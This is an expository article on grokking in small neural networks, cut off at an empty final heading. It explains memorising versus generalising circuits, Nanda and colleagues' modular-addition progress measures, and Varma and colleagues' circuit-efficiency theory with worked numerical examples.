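# Does Grokking Depend on Finding the Pattern Late, and What Decides Which Tasks Grok?

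## What is grokking, and what would it mean for the pattern to be found late?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network that has already fitted its training data. Early in training, the network learns to answer every training example correctly but does little better than chance on unseen examples. Training continues, sometimes for hundreds of times as long as the fitting took, with no apparent improvement. Then accuracy on the unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, an OpenAI report; Power and colleagues had presented the first version at a workshop in 2021.

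Grokking was surprising because people expect further training to change little once a network fits its training data almost perfectly. The textbook prediction is that such a network will overfit permanently, giving good answers on the training set and bad ones elsewhere. The obvious explanation of grokking is that the network memorises first and finds the underlying pattern late. This could be true in more than one sense, and a measurement can rule out one sense without ruling out another. Some networks also memorise and never generalise, which raises the question of what decides the outcome.

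### Filling in a table

Most research on grokking uses small arithmetic tasks, and the standard one is addition modulo a prime number. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. With 97 in place of twelve, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are only 97 numbers, so one table can hold the answers to all 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The experimenter randomly picks a share of the cells as the training set and keeps the rest as the test set. For modulus 5, a split might look like this, with fifteen cells for training and ten, shown as question marks, for testing.

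| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

A list of the fifteen visible answers does not include the answer to 1 + 3. Its mirror image, 3 + 1, is blank too, so swapping the numbers does not help. But someone who notices that each row is the row above shifted by one place can fill in every blank. The table is also finite, so an experimenter can check every held-out cell instead of just a sample. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out this advantage.

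Power and colleagues presented each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6, which a human reader would already know. The network had to work out the properties of each symbol from the equations in which it appeared, much as in a Sudoku. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), not counting those that represent the symbols.

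Their best-known graph shows division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. For this deliberately stark example, they used an unusually long training budget and a configuration that accentuates the delay. In general, the gap was widest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed, and it narrowed with more data.

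### What changes while accuracy stands still

For each question the network computes one score per possible answer, so 97 scores for arithmetic modulo 97. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Training accuracy is the share of training questions that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the same share for the held-out questions. The loss is a finer measure. If $z_j$ is the logit of answer $j$, the loss on one question is

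$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{\text{correct}}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Each training step adjusts the weights in a direction that should lower the average loss over the training set.

Training loss can keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the other 96 by 5. The loss is then about 0.50. If the gap grows to 10, the loss drops to about 0.004, while accuracy stays the same. So the weights keep changing after the model has memorised the training data, even while the accuracy curves are flat.

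Weight decay is a second pressure on the weights, a penalty that steadily shrinks them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write it as an extra term in the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Larger logits usually require larger weights, so weight decay opposes the pressure toward larger logits, and training settles where the two balance.

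Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. One network can contain several at once. A memorising solution is a way of computing the answers that works only on the training examples, like the list of fifteen cells above. A generalising solution also works on unseen inputs. For modular addition, the networks that researchers have analysed place the numbers around a circle and add by rotation. A solution is not tied to particular neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) distinguishes the algorithm a network uses from the circuit that implements it, and in its experiments the same periodic computation appeared both in small, concentrated circuits and in circuits spread over nearly the whole network.

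*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) measures the delay as the number of steps between the memorisation step, when training accuracy first reaches 100%, and the grokking step, when test accuracy first reaches 95%. Its main task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. The set of all 120 such reorderings is called $S_5$. In all twenty runs, training accuracy reached 100% by step 390. The median grokking step was 64,050, but individual runs ranged from 27,600 to 160,500, even though they differed only in their random starting point.

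Some writers define the delay as a ratio instead, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does. Either way, the delay compares when the network memorises the training set with when it generalises, and only generalisation has to do with the pattern. When Jeong and colleagues computed each training step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, the plateau disappeared, partly because generalisation came much sooner and partly because memorisation took about three times as long. A short delay therefore doesn't prove that the network found the pattern quickly.

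### Three events behind the word "late"

Test accuracy depends on the whole network's output, so it can stay low after the network has started to learn the pattern. Suppose a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, whose logits add up. On an unseen question, the generalising circuit contributes 6 to the right answer, while the memorising circuit, which hasn't stored this question, happens to contribute 9 to a wrong one. The network answers wrongly, as it would if the generalising circuit had contributed 1 or 8. The generalising circuit's contribution can therefore grow eightfold without affecting test accuracy. The network answers correctly only once that contribution exceeds the memorising circuit's.

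We can distinguish three events in the development of the generalising solution. It begins to form when the network first shows more of the right structure than random weights would. It becomes sufficient when it could answer the unseen questions by itself, which an experimenter can test by deleting everything else from the computation. It becomes dominant when it outweighs the memorising solution in the full network's output, and test accuracy rises only then.

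Formation, sufficiency and dominance always happen in that order, so if formation is late, the other two are late as well. But sufficiency can be late even when formation is early, and dominance can be late even when formation and sufficiency are both early. The following table shows invented runs, each of which memorises at step 500 and groks at step 50,000.

| Invented run | Begins to form | Sufficient alone | Dominant |
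|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 45,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |
| Slow growth | 1,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |
| Long masking | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 |

These runs look the same in the accuracy curves. With a late start, the network finds the pattern late in the everyday sense. With slow growth, it spends the delay building the solution, so "found late" is only half right. With long masking, it has a working solution for 47,000 steps before the accuracy curves show it, and the late change is the removal of whatever was masking it.

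Masking occurs in real networks. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a fixed set of 1,200 strings of thirty ones and zeros, where the right answer depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones. The network at first memorised the strings with the help of the 27 irrelevant digits. Most of its weights then moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, but test performance jumped only when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits. Modular addition is harder to interpret, but in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) also report that the generalising circuit formed well before test accuracy rose.

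Jeong and colleagues describe a more mixed history for $S_5$. The network's internal representations of the symbols moved towards the right structure long before test accuracy rose. But for much of the delay, the structured part of the output depended on a component that cannot solve the task. The component that the final solution uses overtook it only in the last part of the delay. Whether the network found the pattern early or late depends on which of these events counts as finding it.

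### Rival accounts of the delay

Published explanations disagree about which of these waits is the long one and what determines its length. In the random-search account, training moves randomly among the many weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. In the slow-growth account, the generalising solution starts improving early and continues to improve steadily, but takes most of the delay to become good enough. In the masking account, the generalising solution is good enough early, and the delay is the time training takes to remove the memorising solution. A fourth group of accounts attributes the delay to the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into weight updates) or to the size of the initial weights.

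The random-search account comes from Beren Millidge's blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022), which he labelled mostly speculative. It attributes grokking to noise in training. Training usually computes each step from a random handful of examples, so each step contains some random error. Millidge argued in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) that only this error still moves the weights once the training loss is zero. Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) likewise models the process as Brownian motion. The premise that only noise moves the weights is doubtful for the networks discussed here, because their loss approaches zero without reaching it and so continues to move them. There is also direct evidence against the account. Nanda and colleagues removed the sampling noise by computing every step from the entire training set, and their networks still grokked. When Jeong and colleagues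 raised the power of the noise a hundredfold, the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10. Noise therefore cannot be the only cause of grokking in these runs, though it may well help a network to generalise, as Power and colleagues found on $S_5$.

After memorisation, a network can keep moving slowly in a consistent direction. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove under mild assumptions that training with a small weight decay of strength λ has two phases. The network first fits the data as if there were no weight decay. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, it drifts among the solutions that fit, towards smaller weights, so halving the weight decay would roughly double the wait. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasise the size of the weights. In their account, training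 loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once while its weights are still far from that range.

Accounts of this fourth kind explain how fast the network approaches the solution. They do not by themselves show what the network contains in the meantime, so they are compatible with both slow growth and masking. Jeong and colleagues similarly argue that in group tasks (tasks like $S_5$, built on the multiplication table of a finite group), the task determines the solution and the optimiser affects how fast the network approaches it.

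### Whether a run groks, and when

All of this concerns runs that eventually generalise. A run that never will is easy to confuse with one that needs more time, because every experiment stops at some point. Power and colleagues limited most of their runs to 100,000 steps, and on some operations the network did not generalise in that time. Their division run, the most famous example of grokking, would also have looked like a failure if they had stopped it at that limit.

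The two questions can also have different answers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) compares addition and multiplication modulo a prime, using the same network and settings. All 20 multiplication runs grokked, but for modulus 97 the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. This is odd, because multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Either a small difference between the two tables greatly affects the delay, or the pattern alone does not determine it. The paper argues for the second explanation, and attributes the extra time to the larger weights the network builds up while memorising multiplication.

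Generalisation does not always involve a delay, either. The same paper reports no grokking on sparse parity, the family of tasks that includes the thirty-digit strings. Test and training accuracy passed 95% together. Pearce and colleagues did see a delay on their version, so the type of task alone does not determine whether there is one, and the training settings also matter. They trained over a thousand models on the strings and found that with too little weight decay, the network never got past memorisation. More weight decay produced grokking, and still more made training and test loss fall together. With too much, the network learned nothing.

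That result seems to conflict with a prediction by Varma and colleagues. In their theory, changing the strength of nonzero weight decay can change how long a network takes to grok, but not how much training data it needs to end up with the generalising solution. The tasks and the exact form of the penalty differ, so the result and the prediction may not conflict. Some of the stuck networks may also have only been slow, which we can't tell from runs that have already ended.

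## Is the generalising solution already forming while test accuracy is flat?

Accuracy curves can't show whether the generalising solution is already forming while test accuracy is flat. To find out, an experimenter has to know what the solution looks like inside the network and measure how much of it is present at each training step. Nanda and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113 by working out how the fully trained network adds, then looking for traces of that method earlier in the same training run.

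Their network is a one-layer transformer. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. For each number, the network looks up 128 learned values, called the number's embedding. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, bring the two embeddings together at the equals sign. A block of 512 neurons processes the result, and a final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits.

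The training set contained about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible questions, or 30%. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is a single training step because they computed every update from the whole set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

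### Addition by rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle, each step from one number to the next is a turn of about 3.19 degrees. Adding two numbers modulo 113 then means adding their angles, because a full turn of 360 degrees leads back to the start. For 60 + 70, the angles are about 191.2 and 223.0 degrees, which sum to 414.2. Subtracting a full turn leaves 54.2 degrees, the position of 17, which is the right answer because 130 − 113 = 17.

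The numbers can also go around the circle in larger jumps. If each jump is $k$ places, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $2\pi$ is a full turn. We call $k$ the frequency. The point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle.

Getting from the input to these coordinates is easy, because the embedding is a lookup table and can hold any values. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of $a$ and $b$, the network starts with $\cos\alpha$, $\sin\alpha$, $\cos\beta$ and $\sin\beta$. The harder part is to combine two points into the point for their sum, which requires multiplication:

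$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. The final matrix then compares the sum with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma$, using one more identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

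The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer, so it can serve as a logit.

A single frequency would identify the right answer, but only narrowly. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight places away scores 0.998. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies removes the near-tie. The network in the main run used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the answer eight places away scores about 1.4.

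Nanda and colleagues tested this description by altering the finished network. When they kept only the components of the logits at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' outputs that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

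### Separating the two solutions

Once the algorithm is known, an experimenter can remove its contribution from the network's output, or remove everything else. For each candidate answer, the logits over all 12,769 questions form a 113-by-113 table. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves, much as it would split a sound into pitches. The experimenter can then delete some of the waves, add the rest back together, and measure how well the altered logits predict the correct answers.

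The generalising solution uses only a few waves, at the key frequencies. A memorised list of answers has little of this regularity, so Nanda and colleagues expected it to be spread across all the waves. They used this difference to define two progress measures, quantities that track the generalising solution before test accuracy rises.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the waves at the key frequencies and a constant. This eliminates almost all of the memorising solution, so a low restricted loss means the generalising solution works well on its own.

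Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with only the key frequencies removed. Removing a few frequencies barely affects the memorising solution, so excluded loss stays close to the ordinary training loss while the network relies on memorisation. If excluded loss is high while training loss is low, the network needs the key frequencies even for questions it had earlier memorised.

The two measures divided the main run into three phases.

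| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Training loss is also flat during circuit formation, with the network answering the training questions about as well at epoch 9,000 as at epoch 2,000, but it increasingly answers them by rotation rather than from memory. The sum of the squared weights falls over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives this shift. A run without weight decay supports this. It memorised the training set but never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently did not form.

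Nanda and colleagues conclude that test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the network has learned the generalising mechanism. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also interprets the experiment this way, with "noise" from the memorised solution holding back the general algorithm until the two become competitive. But the circuit was still improving when test accuracy rose, so "learned" here doesn't mean finished. Restricted loss kept falling throughout cleanup, and its curve bent at about the point where grokking began.

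### How gradual change produces a jump

An invented example shows how test accuracy can jump while both solutions change slowly. On every unseen question, the generalising circuit adds $g$ to the right answer's logit, and the memorising circuit adds to a wrong answer's logit. The memorising circuit's contributions are spread evenly across questions from $m - 1$ to $m + 1$, with an average of $m$. Every thousand steps, $g$ grows by 0.6 and $m$ shrinks by 0.4. The last column gives the loss from the generalising circuit alone, with all other logits at zero.

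| Step | Generalising logit $g$ | Average memorising logit $m$ | Test accuracy | Loss from $g$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0% | 3.55 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0% | 2.41 |
| 6,000 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 0% | 1.40 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 9,000 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 0% | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 11,000 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 100% | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 100% | 0.08 |
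| 14,000 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 100% | 0.02 |

Test accuracy rises from 0% to 100% between steps 9,000 and 11,000, although neither circuit changes faster during those steps than it did before. On a training question, both circuits support the right answer. Their combined logit only moves from 10.4 to 12.8 over the whole period, so training accuracy stays at 100%.

The jump is sharp because nearly all the unseen questions cross over at the same time. If the memorising contribution varied by five units either way instead of one, accuracy would take 10,000 steps to climb. In Nanda and colleagues' run, unlike in the example, the weights shrank faster during cleanup than before it, so the real jump combines a crossing with some acceleration.

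The example also shows that when the generalising circuit becomes "sufficient" depends on whether we measure accuracy or loss. At step 2,000 the circuit alone already ranks the right answer first on every question, but it gives that answer a probability of only 3%, and any small disturbance could change the ranking. So the circuit is sufficient for accuracy almost at once, but takes most of the delay to become sufficient for loss.

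### Random search and merging circuits

Random search would not produce steady progress. In *Grokking Grokking*, Millidge argues that a network with far more weights than it needs can fit its training data in so many ways that the weight settings that fit form one connected surface. If training only wandered across this surface, the network should contain no more of the generalising solution at epoch 8,000 than at epoch 2,000, apart from chance fluctuations. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss fell over thousands of epochs. Nanda and colleagues also argue that weight settings containing a working circuit are so rare that a random walk would be unlikely to find them.

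This evidence is weaker against a random walk with a preferred direction. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking*, Millidge models the motion as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines random steps with a steady pull. The pull could produce gradual progress, but then the pull, rather than the noise, would explain most of it. Musat and Boursier et al. derive a slow movement towards smaller weights that requires no noise.

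Another hypothesis, from the early online discussion of grokking, does predict gradual change, with the network merging many narrow circuits into a few broad ones. Suppose one attention head stores the answer to 3 + 4 and another the answer to 10 + 20. Only one training example reinforces each head, and updates for all the other examples tend to erode it. Two examples would reinforce a single head that handled both questions. Training would therefore favour circuits that cover more examples, until one circuit covered the whole table. Along the way the network might learn partly general rules, such as ordinary addition, which is correct whenever the sum is below 113.

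This fits the timing that Nanda and colleagues found, but their results give little support to the proposed route. Ordinary addition alone gives the right answer for about half of the table, so a network that relied on such rules should show some improvement on the test set before the jump, but test loss was flat throughout circuit formation. Memorisation may have masked the partial rules too. Still, the waves that grew during this phase apply to every question from the start, so they look more like a faint general solution growing stronger than like exact local solutions joining up.

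Another part of the hypothesis was that spikes in the training loss mark the moments when circuits merge. But many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without "slingshots", the training instabilities that produce such spikes. The study's measures, restricted and excluded loss, describe the network's output, so they cannot rule out reuse at a lower level, where neurons that once stored individual answers later become parts of the rotation circuit.

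### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Sparse parity, the family of tasks that includes Pearce and colleagues' thirty-digit strings, is a separate test of random search because a searcher gets no hints about which digits matter. If three of 50 digits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess with two right digits and one wrong one gives the correct answer exactly half the time, no better than a guess with none right.

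Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task. Most showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Two findings are evidence against theideas that the networks were searching at random until they suddenly succeeded. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, so some runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The researchers also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples. The time to success stayed nearly the same, so it depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on the examples drawn.

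Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis explains how the network could find the digits that matter without relying on luck. At the start of training, the gradient (the direction to move the weights to lower the loss), averaged over all possible inputs, already differs slightly between the digits that matter and those that don't. Training amplifies this difference step by step. For an idealised network, they prove that the error can stay at 49% or above for almost the whole time before the network succeeds, even though it is making progress throughout.

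Most of these experiments did not involve grokking, however, because the networks received new random examples at every step and so had no fixed training set to memorise. (Grokking did appear in additional experiments with small training sets.) Without memorisation, the result is more useful for separating slow growth from masking. There was no memorising solution to hide a finished generalising one, and accuracy was flat because the generalising solution was still too weak.

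Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined networks that do grok on sparse parity. Before the transition, a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly determines the predictions, and afterwards a sparse subnetwork does. The weights of a small group of neurons grow rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly decay. This closely resembles the crossing in the invented example, except that the growth is fast. It is good evidence that two largely separate solutions compete, but weaker evidence that the generalising one starts forming early. Pearce and colleagues saw weights move smoothly on their thirty-digit strings, which is closer to the modular-addition result.

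### Is early formation an effect of hindsight?

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, which could create a false appearance of steady progress. If you pick the five of 56 frequencies that end up strongest, their histories will tend to slope upwards, just as this year's best-performing shares will seem to have been climbing for months. To avoid this, they also computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies will end up strongest. The resulting curves were broadly similar to the originals.

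This version still assumes that the solution consists of waves. That is natural for modular addition, but it is less obvious what to measure for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that even multiplication needs a different indicator. A good measure for addition is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while a better one for multiplication is how strongly each frequency is weighted towards either its cosine or its sine.

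A less obvious problem is that the filter behind restricted loss contains the pattern. A pure lookup table that gives a logit of 20 to the right answer on every training question and zeros everywhere else has no information about unseen questions. But its stored answers are all correct, so they weakly reflect the rule, and the filter extends that weak signal to the whole table. With the five key frequencies, the filtered logits would favour the right answer on most unseen questions, and the loss would be about 4.2 instead of 4.73.

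High accuracy after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the network has a generalising circuit. A large fall in restricted loss is much better evidence, because a trace this faint can lower the loss only slightly. The trace should also be present as soon as the network memorises the data, but Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss was still high then and fell afterwards.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, makes the more general objection that a change in a measure before grokking does not by itself show that the measure has detected a circuit. In every run in that paper that grokked, memorisation came first, so any quantity that changes while a network fits its training set will also change before grokking.

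For the modular-addition result, the direction of change matters more than the head start. Excluded loss falls while the network memorises, then rises once memorisation is complete. The rise alone could mean only that weight decay is eroding the stored answers. But training loss stays flat, so something must be replacing what the network loses, and it must lie in the key frequencies, the only part that excluded loss leaves out. Restricted loss falls at the same time, which confirms that this part is getting better at the task. This combination is unlikely to be a by-product of fitting the training set.

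It is less certain how widely the result applies. The same three phases appeared in the other four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the main settings. All five had memorised the training set by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times. A two-layer network showed a similar gradual change in excluded loss. However, these are all small transformers trained on one task. Even for modular addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. In some of Sivasankar's runs on modular multiplication, structure became visible only when the network generalised or later. The measure used in those runs looks at one part of the network and can miss structure elsewhere, so the runs do not establish a late start, but they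 do mean that an early start needs checking for each task.

### Which kind of lateness remains

In modular addition, the generalising solution grows from about epoch 1,400, some 8,000 epochs before test loss drops. It outweighs memorisation in the full network's output only much later.

The circuit becomes sufficient for generalisation somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the test used. Nanda and colleagues found that, during training, the logits at the key frequencies gave more accurate answers than the full network did, and they take this to mean that the network could generalise before it had removed the noise. Some masking therefore seems likely, although filtered accuracy is a more lenient test than restricted loss. By restricted loss, the circuit was still improving substantially when grokking began. Their main run thus looks mostly like slow growth, with masking that matters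 most towards the end, similar to the mixed history that Jeong and colleagues describe for $S_5$.

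## Must the generalising solution be learned more slowly than the memorised one?

Slow growth like that in Nanda and colleagues' main run does not produce grokking by itself. If a network learned a rule slowly and memorised nothing, its training and test accuracy would both stay low until it had learned the rule. For test accuracy to rise later than training accuracy, the network also needs a quicker way to fit the training data, and something must later make it stop using that fit.

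Varma and colleagues build these requirements into a theory with three ingredients. First, two kinds of circuit can fit the training data, one that generalises and one that only memorises. Second, the generalising circuit is more efficient. Third, the network learns it more slowly, so the memorising circuit is stronger early in training.

A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given total weight size. If one circuit needs weights of total size 10 to give the right answer a logit of 8, and another needs weights of size 20 for the same logit, the first is more efficient. The loss on a training question depends only on the sum of the two circuits' logits, so training can shift a little of the logit from the second circuit to the first without changing the loss. This lowers the weight-decay penalty, because the first circuit produces the same logit with smaller weights.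 Many such shifts replace memorised answers with computed ones while training accuracy stays at 100%. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so the generalising circuit is more efficient only above a critical dataset size.

This explanation depends on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it, although more slowly. Varma and his co-authors call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent similarly favours efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty.

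### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that uses two fixed lookup tables instead of a neural network, for a task with 113 possible answers. The generalising table adds $w_G$ to the right answer's logit on every question. The memorising table adds $w_M$ to the right answer's logit on training questions, but to a wrong answer's logit on unseen ones. Training changes only $w_G$ and $w_M$. The simulation therefore answers unseen questions correctly once $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$.

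Each table has a size $P$, the total weight size it needs when $w = 1$, so a smaller $P$ means a more efficient table. A table's weight-decay penalty is proportional to $P^2 w^{5/3}$.

The simulation controls the speed of learning by making each weight the product of two subweights and training those. The first subweight starts at zero, so neither table has any effect at the start. The second subweight's starting value sets the speed, because the gradient on each subweight is proportional to the other.

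| Run | $P$, generalising | $P$, memorising | Second subweight, generalising | Second subweight, memorising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Grokking |
| No efficiency advantage | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

Only the first run groks. Its generalising table starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then takes over from the memorising table, while the total weight size falls.

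The penalty formula shows why the takeover happens. Suppose the two weights add up to 9. Before multiplying by the strength of weight decay, the penalty is about 156 if the memorising table supplies the whole total and about 39 if the generalising table does. The lowest penalty, 36, comes from giving 8 to the generalising table and 1 to the memorising table. On an unseen question, the right answer then has a logit of 8 and the wrong one has 1. In the second run the best split is the reverse, so the wrong answer has the higher logit.

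### How a starting value becomes a delay

We can work out the effect of the starting value by assuming a constant gradient $g$ on the weight and ignoring weight decay. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two subweights, starting at 0 and $s$. Each grows in proportion to the other:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = g v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = g u$$

The solution is $u = s\sinh(gt)$ and $v = s\cosh(gt)$, so the weight is

$$uv = \frac{s^2}{2}\sinh(2gt)$$

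The function sinh soon grows exponentially. The weight reaches 1 when $gt$ is about 0.72 with $s = 1$, about 5.3 with $s = 0.01$, and about 6.0 with the simulation's value of $s = 0.005$. A starting value 200 times smaller therefore makes the wait only about eight times longer.

That is too short to explain the simulated delay. With the simulation's step size of 0.01, the generalising table would reach a weight of 1 after about 600 steps if the gradient stayed at its starting value of nearly 1. In the actual run, it had barely started to grow by step 2,500, because the memorising table removes most of the training error that would otherwise make the generalising table grow. The gradient equals the probability that the network gives to wrong answers on the training questions, which falls from 112/113 to about 0.09 by the time the memorising table has raised the correct logit to 7.

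The same equations show that slow learning alone would lead to permanent memorisation. Both tables receive the same gradient, so without weight decay the ratio of their weights would stay fixed at $0.005^2$, or 1 to 40,000. With weight decay, the memorising table stops growing when the penalty balances the gradient. The penalty on the tiny generalising weight is still much weaker than the gradient, so that weight keeps growing. The generalising solution starts behind because it is learned more slowly, but its greater efficiency lets it overtake memorisation.

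The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but not that they are necessary. Removing slow learning prevents grokking in this simulation, but a real network might produce a delay in some other way. Varma and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as a quantitative model of real training.

One large difference from a real network is that the simulation's generalising table is complete and correct from the first step. Learning the table only means increasing its weight, whereas a real network also has to build the circuit. So the simulation produces a delay with slow learning, but without finding the solution late.

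Another difference is that the two tables interact only when their logits are added. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Varma called this independence "completely unrealistic". In a real network the two circuits share many weights and probably compete for them, so it is unclear whether each circuit has its own learning speed.

Measurements from a real network also fit the simulation only loosely. In one modular-addition run that Varma and colleagues examined, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By about step 1,500, the generalising circuit was contributing more to the correct logit than the memorising circuit. In the simulation, test accuracy would have jumped then, but in the real run test loss started to fall only at step 3,500. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution.

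### Why might a generalising circuit be slow to learn?

Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, has proposed that they do so because they have several parts, each useful only when the others work. In the rotation circuit, for example, improving the embedding hardly lowers the loss while the final matrix is still random. The gradient on every part is therefore weak early in training. Memorisation doesn't have this problem, because each stored answer lowers the loss by itself.

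To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a circuit's logit is the product of several parts, each starting at 0.01, and the gradient on the logit is constant at 1.

| Number of parts | Time for the logit to reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

With three parts, the logit is still 0.001 at time 90, and it rises to 1 in the last nine units of time. Composition would therefore explain a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, even in a network that memorises nothing. Nanda observed such phase changes in modular addition and three other small tasks when he gave the network plenty of data. This suggests that the slow start doesn't depend on memorisation, though it doesn't prove that composition is the cause.

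The account has two gaps. The first is what starts the process, since there would be no gradient if every part started at exactly zero. Varma told Filan that the most plausible idea he had heard was that the random starting weights already contain very weak versions of the right circuits. This is similar to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, in which training strengthens a useful subnetwork that was present by luck. The idea is supported by Varma and colleagues' observation that the frequencies a network ends up using for modular addition are typically the ones that were strongest in its random starting weights.

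The other gap is that it is not obvious why memorisation is quick, since memorised answers also have to pass through several layers of the network. Varma said in the interview that a random network more or less contains a memorising circuit already, and training only has to fill in the values. This intuition is plausible because random weights will usually turn different questions into different internal patterns, but it is not based on a measurement.

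Slow learning may also have different causes in different tasks. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on non-algorithmic data by starting the network with very large weights. Varma and colleagues accept that large starting weights cause the slow learning in those tasks, but expect a different cause in modular arithmetic. The question is still open in more recent work. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* treats the length of the delay as unexplained before offering its own account. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests that the competing accounts may describe different aspects of one process. For example, composition and large starting weights could both slow learning in the same network.

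### Fast and slow patterns

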